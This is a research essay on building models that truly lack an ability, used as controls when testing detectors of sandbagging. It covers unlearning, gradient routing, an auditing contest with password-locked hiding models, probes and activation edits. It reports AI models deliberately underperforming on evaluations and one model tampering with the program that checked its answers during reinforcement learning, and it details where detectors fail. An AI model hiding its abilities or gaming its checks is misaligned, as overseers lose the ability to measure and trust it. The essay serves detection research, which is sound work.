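A depth of 0 means the ability came back as easily as it does after plain unlearning, and 1 means it was as hard to restore as in a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

In the language test, depth increased roughly in line with the computation spent, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the training. That figure excludes the computation used to pretrain the original model, but a researcher who wants a capable model to compare with the control needs the original anyway.

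UNDO worked less well on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Gemma relearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material more slowly after UNDO than after unlearning alone, but UNDO balanced resistance and general ability no better than other methods designed to resist relearning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's pretraining, whereas in the small tests an α of 0.6 had required 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. With α at 0.6, Gemma's MMLU score stayed at 25%, which is chance. They settled for 0.25, which brought the score back to 49%, compared with 55% for the original model.

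Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that more training would fix the problem. They also set β to zero for Gemma, so the student began as the unlearned teacher with its weights shrunk by a quarter and no noise added. The information argument above doesn't cover this case, because the student gets the teacher's weights as well as its outputs, and I(θ; Y) could be large even if the outputs are uninformative. Starting from random weights is much safer for an inability control.

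### What a teacher's probabilities give away

A student that starts from random weights could still pick up unwanted knowledge from the teacher's probabilities. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether these probabilities can reveal facts that the student never sees. They randomly assigned one of three labels to each of a set of random points on a plane, then trained a small teacher network until it had memorised them all. A student trained on 60% of the points with only their labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, no better than guessing. When it trained with the teacher's probabilities, it got about 50% right. Because the labels were random, the extra information must have come from the teacher.

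In a second test, the teacher was a small network built like a language model. It had memorised 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock) without discovering the rule. Once a student had trained on enough of these sums, it correctly answered all the others the teacher had memorised.

How much leaks depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the teacher's probabilities more or less even. If the teacher gives option k a score z(k), its probability at temperature τ is

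exp(z(k)/τ) / sum over all options j of exp(z(j)/τ).

If three options have scores of 10, 4 and 0, the first gets practically all the probability at τ = 0.1, so a student gets almost no information about how the teacher ranked the other two. At τ = 10 the probabilities are 52%, 29% and 19%, which shows the full ranking. In the arithmetic test, students learned most about the teacher's memorised sums at τ = 10, and at τ = 0.1 their results no longer depended on the teacher.

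These teachers weren't hiding anything, whereas an unlearned teacher gives scrambled probabilities on the forget set. But unlearning may not scramble its predictions on neighbouring subjects, and those can also carry traces of the forgotten material. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) points out that even if a teacher's outputs for deleted classes are masked, its relative probabilities for the remaining classes still reflect the deleted data.

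The relearning curves of Lee and colleagues suggest that little Korean or multiplication leaked from teacher to student. But the curves are a poor test for individual facts, because a few dozen leaked facts would hardly change them. A better test would be to apply Deeb and Roger's procedure to a distilled student, using a set of random birthdays. Distilling at a low temperature should reduce the leak, although students then need more examples to learn what the teacher knows.

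If the leak is small, distillation could also produce a control for a password-locked model. The researcher would distil the locked model into a randomly initialized student, using only prompts without the password. The student should learn to give the same wrong answers in the same style, without acquiring the ability behind the password. Its failures would then match the locked model's question by question, which is hard to arrange with a smaller model. Lee and colleagues tested only unlearned teachers, so this is still only a promising idea.

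### Sending updates to chosen weights

The other approach needs no teacher. In each training step, the training program computes the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's prediction error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks parts of this calculation depending on the text, so that material on one subject changes only one region of the model, then deletes that region after training.

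Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (which carry information between positions in the text) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward block. The table shows what happens in one step, where F is the weights of these reserved parts and R is all the other weights.

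| Text in this step | Weights used to predict | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | F and R | F only |
| Labelled as not biology | R only | R only |
| Unlabelled | F and R | F and R |

When a text is labelled as biology, such as an article on photosynthesis, the model predicts each word with all its weights. The program computes the full gradient, then sets R's part of it to zero so that only F learns from the text. When a text is labelled as not biology, such as an article on a naval battle, the program switches F off before the model predicts anything. This trains R to work without F, as it must once F is deleted. In the experiment, 10% of the non-biology text had this label, and the model trained normally on the other 90%. After training, the researchers deleted F by setting all its weights to zero.

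Biology that the labels miss can still change R. Cloud and colleagues suggest that F nevertheless takes in most of what the model learns from it, an effect they call absorption. Once F predicts biology well, it also lowers the error on unlabelled biology, which leaves R less to learn. In one experiment, they confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in its activations. The words most closely tied to that number afterwards included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

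Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the knowledge to be removed ends up outside F. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked. A data filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

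The test is easier than real use because the unlabelled stories were a random sample and therefore closely resembled the labelled ones. In practice, a classifier tends to miss the documents least like its training examples.

### Costs and relearning

Shilov and colleagues measure each Wikipedia model's knowledge as the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same prediction error. Their weak filter removed only biology articles, while their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

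| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the time saved by filtering was used to train them on more general articles. Masking removed the most biology, but it also removed a good deal more medicine and chemistry than the weak filter did. A researcher who needs the control to be normal in neighbouring subjects might well prefer the weak filter.

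The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other articles. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 350.

The masked model may have resisted relearning biology partly because it was slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The masked model regained its knowledge of biology faster at first, and then the two curves converged. They conclude that the deletion may have removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

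The original version of gradient routing was less robust. In a test on children's stories about forests, with every story correctly labelled, Cloud and colleagues found that it resisted relearning no better than RMU after correcting for general damage, and that data filtering resisted it best. When they left some of the forest stories unlabelled, routing did better than filtering but made the model worse on other stories. They also note that the results depend heavily on the settings.

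Deletion can also damage unrelated abilities, as it did in their largest model, which has 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 words connected with virology and then deleted the region. The prediction error rose by 1.69 on papers from WMDP's biology forget set and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. Its error was still 0.18 above the original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on web text. The knowledge had apparently been concentrated in the deleted region, though retraining on two papers is a very weak relearning attack.

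### Larger runs

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the idea up to models with five billion weights. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on a subject's text always updates that subject's module, and in half of the steps it also updates the shared weights. At every size, the model with its modules switched off closely matched a model trained on filtered data, and both were more resistant to fine-tuning at larger sizes.

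With correct labels on only half the text, the 800-million-weight model trained with routing did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. With data filtering, the figure was 85%. Routing was clearly better, but it still left the model with substantial ability in those subjects. Part of that ability is general skill at predicting English and code, which helps with any subject.

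The scaling experiment has gaps that matter for controls. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at two billion and at five billion parameters, and the five-billion model's virology score didn't fit the trend. They measured prediction error but didn't test the models with exams. They also don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation between modules and shared weights.

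*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to finished models during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B had to solve Countdown puzzles in code and could cheat by tampering with the program that checked its answer. A monitor could detect only one of three ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised the attempts it flagged, the model learned a different cheat and used it about 26% of the time. When they instead sent the updates from flagged attempts to a set of added neurons, the full model cheated on up to 38% of attempts, but deleting those neurons nearly eliminated all three kinds of cheating.

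This is better evidence for absorption than the Spanish stories, because the monitor's errors were systematic. But it doesn't provide an inability control, because the model can presumably still tamper with a checking program and has only lost the tendency to do so. Alex Cloud is a co-author of all five papers on routing and on distillation after unlearning, so the larger runs extend the original work more than they independently replicate it.

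### Two models from one training run

Routing is very useful for testing a detector because one training run produces two models. The full model has the ability, and a copy with the chosen weights deleted should lack it. They share every other weight. Two models from separate pretraining runs would also differ by chance, as Yang and Yeung's repeated references did.

Modules give the researcher more choice, since Roland and colleagues can make 16 combinations of abilities from one model with four modules. They can also restore an ability gradually by multiplying its module's output by a number between 0 and 1, without changing performance on general text. A researcher could use this to match a comparison model's score exactly to that of a model hiding its ability, though the comparison model would then have a reduced ability rather than lack it entirely.

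The pair is useful only if the full model is good at the subject, and in Shilov and colleagues' main experiment it wasn't. Before deletion, that model was about as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. The reserved weights were too few to learn the subject well, and biology text couldn't change the rest of the model. The researchers therefore tried a looser version with four times as many reserved units, in which biology text could also change the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and some of the shared feed-forward weights. The full model then reached 70%. But the copy kept 12% after deletion, compared with 5% for the weak filter, so researchers have to trade off ability in the full model against its absence in the control.

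A simpler method produces such a pair when the labels are good. Roland and colleagues also pretrained a model on filtered text, froze it, and trained a small removable add-on for each subject. This worked about as well as routing in their main tests. Without the add-on, the model is a filtered model, so its lack of knowledge doesn't depend on how well the routing worked. With half the labels missing, the method did no better than filtering, as one would expect.

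Whichever method the researcher uses, the two models differ in a known place. The extra weights affect the full model's activations on all kinds of text, and a probe could learn to recognise this effect. Switching on a different module in the control, such as the one for Lisp, would partly fix this, since both models would then have an active module.

As with filtered models, the researcher still has to train the full model to hide its ability and give the control comparable fine-tuning. It is safer to delete the module first and then fine-tune the control on the poor answers alone. Putting a password lock on the full model before deleting the module would give both models exactly the same fine-tuning, but the lock involves training on good answers about the subject, and some of that knowledge could end up in the shared weights and remain after the deletion.

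## Testing detectors against models that are not hiding anything

Researchers who test a detector of hidden ability usually focus on how many hiding models it catches. They have paid less attention to how often it flags honest models, and least to honest models that lack the ability. The most thorough test of false alarms so far is the contest Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute, because one team built honest models to look suspicious.

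### The honest models in the contest

A team of builders prepared five models, and a team of auditors had to work out which ones were hiding an ability and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, coding, hard science questions, hacking challenges, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. For reference, the auditors had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that they knew to be honest.

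In phase one, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. In phase two, they had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. To win, they had to put the probability of hiding at 90% or more for every hiding model and at 50% or less for every honest one.

| Model | What it does | Auditors' probability of hiding, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
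| Cedar | Hides ability on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hides hacking ability only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives and repeats the answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a padded copy of the trusted reference | 95% | 95% |

Both hiding models, Oak and Cedar, imitated a weaker model. In phase one, the auditors correctly flagged Oak but missed Cedar and wrongly flagged all three honest models. In phase two, they caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but they changed their minds about Oak and were still wrong about the other two honest models, so they got two of the five right. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. The auditors' percentages may exaggerate their real confidence, because the rules rewarded them for going above 90%.

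Of the models in the contest, Yew comes closest to being an inability control. The builders took the trusted reference and inserted 300 layers that pass their input on unchanged. This raised the number of weights from 8 billion to 73 billion without otherwise changing the model's computation, so Yew has the size of a strong model but the ability of a weak one. In phase one, the auditors gave Yew the highest probability of hiding an ability, even though they had the unpadded version to compare it with. They were suspicious partly because Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors expected every model in the contest to be more capable than the reference, and grew suspicious when one wasn't. Auditors would probably react the same way to any large model that truly lacks an ability.

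The contest had no other models of this kind, because the rule that honest models could lose at most five points excluded nearly all of them. Yew satisfied the rule because it came from a weak model. Fine-tuning had lowered Baobab's and Maple's scores on the hacking challenges by about ten points each, so the builders withdrew that test for both. The hacking test was the closest of the five to a test of dangerous ability, and the contest doesn't show how the auditors would have judged a model that had become worse at it. Models pretrained on filtered data could fill this gap.

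Before the contest, the teams held a practice round in which the three honest models were unaltered public models. The auditors gave these models 15%, 15% and 30% probabilities of hiding an ability, so they raised no false alarms. In the contest, where the honest models had been altered, the auditors raised false alarms on all three. The comparison is rough because the hiding models and some of the auditors had also changed, but it suggests that a false-positive rate measured only on unaltered public models will be too low.

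### What one demonstration does to an honest model

In phase two, the auditors fine-tuned a model on a single worked solution written by a stronger model, for up to 64 passes, and kept the saved copy that improved most. They hoped that one example would release a hidden ability but teach an honest model very little. They ran out of time for some combinations, so Taylor and colleagues completed those after the contest. The table gives the gains in percentage points. Bold marks tests where a model was hiding at least ten points of ability, as measured with its password.

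| Test | Cedar (hiding) | Oak (hiding) | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | **17** | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Coding | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Hacking challenges | **28** | **36** | – | – | 7 | 4 |
| Science questions | 17 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | **41** | – | 70 | 54 | – | 3 |

The method recovered every hidden ability, so it worked very well as elicitation. It is less reliable as a detector, because the two largest gains in the table came from honest models. The tic-tac-toe opponent always plays the same way, so a model can do well in every game by copying the moves from a single demonstration. Prompting had already misled the auditors in the same way in phase one. When they showed Maple a successful game, its success rate rose from 5% to 48%, and they took this as strong evidence that it was hiding an ability.

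Without tic-tac-toe, the results look much better. The gains in bold are 17, 28 and 36 points, while no honest model gained more than 10. A threshold of 13 points would also catch Cedar on the science questions, where it was hiding 8 points. But such a threshold is easy to find after seeing the answers. The auditors had to decide without them, and they kept suspecting Baobab because it gained 10 points in science. The trusted reference had also gained 10 points on the reasoning puzzles, which made the auditors less confident in the method.

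A password may not reveal everything a model can do. With the password, Oak's hacking score rose 13 points to 41%, but the model it came from had scored 56%, and Oak itself reached 64% after one demonstration. The builders' training had apparently suppressed some ability that the password did not restore, so the gain from a password is better treated as a minimum estimate of the hidden ability.

In a commentary on the contest, Taylor and Bloom point out that password locking has the same structure as ordinary under-elicitation, because in both cases the model does better when something about its situation changes. They suggest that the builders could have fine-tuned the honest models on the tests beforehand, which would have left little for the auditors to bring out. They add that real models won't arrive already fine-tuned this way. In a controlled experiment, it is still a good idea if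 researchers bring out the original model's full ability before making any other changes. They can then build both the hiding model and its honest counterpart from the result.

Some outside testers can't use this method because it requires training a model. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers don't always have the access to do that.

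### Scores below chance

A model with no knowledge of a subject should score at chance. A tester can therefore set the below-chance test's false-positive rate in advance, which is unusual among detectors. With a 5% threshold, the test will flag about one in twenty such models.

The test's main weakness is that it misses models that are underperforming. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested three small models on 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question. When the prompt told the models to underperform, the lowest of the 12 scores (one per model per subject) was 15.6%, above the 10% expected by chance. When the prompt told them to pick the answer they considered least likely to be right, two of the models scored between 2.4% and 12%. Those two could avoid right answers, but they didn't do so when told to underperform.

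This test could also flag an inability control, most simply if the model tends to choose certain positions. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose option E or F for 58% of its answers. An ignorant model might have a similar habit without being told to underperform. The study kept the options in a fixed order, so if E were the right answer to only 5% of the questions, a model that always chose E would score 5% and be flagged. Shuffling the options for each question removes this problem.

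Shuffling the answer options doesn't help with a model that has learned false facts. If its training text said that a certain virus spreads through water, and "water" is one of the wrong options, the model will choose it wherever it appears. Enough of these errors would bring the score below chance, even though the model is answering as well as it can. O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on invented biology would be good controls for this case.

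### Noise added to the weights

Tice and colleagues' test adds random noise to a model's weights and looks for an improvement. Taylor and colleagues describe the measure as

improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise.

Noise can't uncover an ability that a model lacks, but the model's ratio will still tend to exceed the ideal value of 1 because the formula picks the best of several noisy results. Suppose a model guesses on 100 questions with four options each, and a researcher tries ten noise levels. Its expected score is 25% every time, but luck moves each score by about 4.3 points, so the best of ten will average nearly 32%. The ratio is then about 1.27. A capable model with an expected score of 90% at every noise level would reach only about 1.05 by luck. The measure is therefore biased against models that lack the ability.

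This bias is large compared with the effect Taylor and colleagues found. They tried a version of the test on Cedar and Oak after the contest, and the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were hiding ability and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Models that were only prompted to underperform had ratios of about 2. Because a difference of 0.05 is so small, a researcher would need to run the test with the same noise levels and number of questions on an inability control of similar size to know what ratio to expect by chance.

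### Probes

Most deception probes learn from examples in which a model follows an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The auditors trained theirs on true and false statements, each paired with an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. If a model lacks an ability, such a probe should give about the same reading during a test of that ability as during ordinary conversation, even though the model gets most of the test answers wrong.

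The contest provides one encouraging comparison. Cedar imitated the trusted reference, so the two make similar mistakes, yet the probe readings were generally higher on Cedar. They were also higher on Cedar without its password than with it, even when Taylor and colleagues compared only right answers or only wrong ones, so the probe was not just responding to errors. But this is a single pair of models of very different sizes, and on tic-tac-toe the readings were higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered. The probes didn't work at all on Oak.

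The honest models caused two kinds of false alarm. Baobab's double negatives set off the probe, probably because a probe trained on true and false statements responds similarly to denying something and lying about it. The auditors could see this but had no way to correct for it. Maple's readings looked high only because the auditors had compared them with a handful of short chats on subjects such as the capital of France. When Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set of conversations, the difference disappeared.

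A deception probe could reasonably respond to an inability control that has to choose an answer without knowing which is right, because the control is then asserting something it has no grounds to believe. Researchers can test for this by letting the control say that it doesn't know and checking whether the probe's score falls.

The auditors checked their probes by telling each model to underperform and seeing whether the probe's readings rose as the model's score fell. Oak's probe failed this check, so they rightly ignored it. An auditor can't run this check on a model that already scores at chance, because its score has little room to fall. They would have to check the probe on a subject the model knows and assume the probe works equally well on the subject it doesn't know.

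### Edits to a model's internal activity

Some researchers try to release a hidden ability by changing a model's activations while it runs, without altering its weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, run a password-locked model on the same questions with and without its password. At each layer, they find the direction v, of length one, that leads from the average activation without the password to the average with it. They then run the model without the password and replace each activation h with

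h + (t − h·v) v,

where h·v is the position of h along v, and t is the position of the average activation with the password. The edit changes the activations along one direction at each chosen layer and leaves the rest of them alone.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports that editing five layers restored between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability in eleven locked models. Editing along a random direction restored at most 1%, and adding noise to the weights restored at most 3%. Editing only one layer restored at least 70% of the ability in 28 of 33 runs, though not in models that also had circuit breaking.

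Both papers measure success as

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy while hiding) / (accuracy when honest − accuracy while hiding).

This ratio does not work for an inability control. A model with no hidden ability does equally badly under both conditions, so the denominator is zero. In a real test, chance would probably produce a small difference instead, which is just as unhelpful. If the two conditions differ by one point and the edit raises the score by two, the recovery is 200%. Le and colleagues found the ratio noisy even with gaps of 30 to 50 points. Tan and colleagues included a trained model only if its two scores differed by at least 20 points. This rule keeps the ratio meaningful but excludes every model that lacks the ability.

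Le and colleagues did include two other checks. They tried a random direction, which should do nothing, and they applied the edit to the model in its honest condition, which should do no harm. These are useful, but neither reveals what the edit does to a model with nothing to recover. For that, researchers need to compare raw gains:

excess gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before, suspect model) − (accuracy after − accuracy before, control).

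If the suspect model goes from 30% to 80% and the control goes from 30% to 34%, the suspect gains 46 points more than the control. The same comparison works whether or not the control improves.

The control should gain very little from the edit, which is the same for every question and so can't supply the answers. A model that avoids right answers could gain a good deal more, even from an edit that only scrambles its choices. One of Le and colleagues' models, which was trained by reinforcement learning to fail whenever the prompt announced an evaluation, scored 4% with the announcement and 85% without it. If an edit made it guess at random among four options, it would score 25%, and the formula would give a recovery of 26%. An ignorant model can't start at 4% when the options are shuffled, so it can't serve as a matched control here. Researchers should pair the ignorant model with a hiding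 model whose wrong answers resemble those of a weak model.

Le and colleagues also used the direction v as a detector, by measuring how far along it an activation lies. A direction found on school science questions separated hiding from honest answers almost perfectly on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. But in their password-locked models, the password was present for every honest answer and absent for every hiding one, so the detector could have been responding partly to the password. A control model that lacks the ability, but has learned to react to the same password in some harmless way, would help settle this.

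The detector also failed when the direction came from models that had learned to hide in a different way. It scored a random hiding answer above a random honest one 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and this figure ranged from 0% to 100% between runs. This is a serious limitation because an auditor seldom knows how a suspect model came to hide an ability.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report changes in accuracy directly, which makes their results easier to compare with a control. They recorded the activity of a model's attention heads when the prompt asked for right answers and again when it encouraged wrong ones. In all four models they tested, heads that normally work together became less closely linked under the second prompt. They then switched off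 the heads that had lost the most links. With those heads off and five solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B's score on a broad academic test rose from 16.5% to 47.1%, while the examples alone raised it only to 20%.

Editing these heads brought out more of the ability, on average, than editing randomly chosen ones, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. As with the August studies, the main experiments don't include a model that lacks the knowledge. Such a model could also help explain the weaker links between heads. If the links weakened just as much when it read the same instruction, the effect would come from processing the instruction rather than from withholding an answer.

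### Giving the controls the same fine-tuning

A detector may respond to fine-tuning alone, as Soopal and colleagues' probe did. Taylor and colleagues gave some honest models odd habits partly to stop the auditors from winning just by detecting fine-tuning. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations.

Even in the contest, the amount of fine-tuning was very unequal. Cedar's training covered about 78 million tokens. Baobab's training set had about 10 million, Maple's run used at most 7 million, and Yew had no training. The two hiding models came from the same Llama model, while the honest ones came from three others. These differences gave the auditors little help, because they were not allowed to compare the suspect models with one another or work out where each came from. But anyone who used the five released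 models to develop a new detector could easily end up with one that recognises heavy fine-tuning or Llama-3.3-70B rather than a hidden ability.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) warned that a probe may do well because it is flexible enough to learn almost any labels, so they also trained probes on random labels and checked that those did badly. The same check would be useful here because, with thousands of activations and only a few models, a probe can probably find some difference between any two groups of models. If it separates the models just as well after a researcher shuffles the labels "hiding" and "honest", its success is no evidence that it detects hiding.

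Training a capable model and an ignorant one on the same poor answers for the same number of steps may not change them equally. The capable model has to change a lot to produce those answers, while the ignorant one may already give similar answers and hardly change. Fine-tuning would then leave much stronger traces in the capable model. Researchers should therefore measure how far the weights and activations have moved, as well as counting steps. They could train the ignorant model on something else too, such as a new answer format that depends on the password, until the changes are about the same size.

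### Crossing ability with fine-tuning

A detector might flag a model because it is hiding an ability, because it was fine-tuned, or because it gives wrong answers. A test with only two kinds of model can't show which of these caused the flag. Researchers can find out by building models with and without the ability and fine-tuning some of each. The table shows which of these models three hypothetical detectors would flag.

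| Model | Detector of hiding | Detector of fine-tuning | Detector of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability, no fine-tuning | No | No | No |
| Has the ability, fine-tuned to hide it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the ability, harmless fine-tuning | No | Yes | No |
| Lacks the ability, no fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |
| Lacks the ability, fine-tuned on the same poor answers | No | Yes | Yes |

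If researchers test only the models in the first two rows, all three detectors look perfect. The detector of fine-tuning fails on the third row, and the detector of wrong answers fails on the fourth. The fifth row is needed because a detector might respond only when fine-tuning and wrong answers occur together. Only a detector of hiding would flag the model in the second row but not the one in the fifth.

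For a detector that gives a score instead of a verdict, the researcher can subtract the effect of fine-tuning on the models that lack the ability:

effect of hiding = (able, hiding − able, untouched) − (unable, fine-tuned − unable, untouched).

In an invented example, a probe gives the four models average scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, in the order they appear in the formula. Fine-tuning raises the score by 0.7 in the capable model and by 0.3 in the incapable one, so about 0.4 of the rise can be attributed to hiding. Without the incapable models, researchers would have attributed the full 0.7 to hiding.

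The models that lack the ability would ideally come from pretraining on filtered data, or from deleting a module that holds the subject. Their fine-tuning on that subject should use only the poor answers. To keep the password meaningful, the researcher could pair it with good answers on an unrelated subject. The researcher should also test these models with any near misses of the password tried on the hiding model. Tan and colleagues found that internal traces of a wrong password, in the same format as the right one, released the hidden ability just as fully.

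### How many controls a test needs

The contest had three honest models. If the auditors had cleared all three, this would have been weak evidence that their methods rarely raise false alarms. With a true false-positive rate of p, the chance of seeing no false alarms on n independent controls is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is therefore

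p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector raises no false alarms on three control models that truly lack the ability, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still 63%. A detector that wrongly flags more than half of all honest models could therefore pass such a test. To bring the limit below 5%, a researcher needs 59 controls with no false alarms, or 93 with one. Bringing it below 1% takes 299 controls with no false alarms. When honest models greatly outnumber hiding ones, even a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are honest.

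By the same arithmetic, the auditors' three false alarms on three honest models imply a true false-alarm rate of at least 37% for similar auditors and honest models built the same way. The builders designed those models to look suspicious, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary ones. Taylor and Bloom say that ten models, including the practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

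Asking each model more questions does not reduce the number of models needed. A thousand questions can measure very precisely how a detector responds to one control, but they don't show how the detector would respond to another.

The controls also have to be reasonably independent. Fine-tuning one filtered model 59 times with different random seeds takes little compute, but if a detector wrongly flags that model, it will probably wrongly flag all 59 copies. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of controls by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of copies per original model and r is how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, sixty controls made from six originals count as about 11 independent ones. Even if the detector flagged none of them, that would only show that its false-positive rate is below about 24%.

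It is therefore better to use many original models with a few copies each than the reverse. The contest also supports this, because different honest models improved under different prompts, so the trusted reference misled the auditors about how much improvement was normal. But originals are expensive, since each one that lacks a subject because of its pretraining needs its own pretraining run. Researchers who can afford only a few should report the upper limit on the false-positive rate alongside the number of false alarms, so that readers don't mistake zero false alarms on three models for a low rate.
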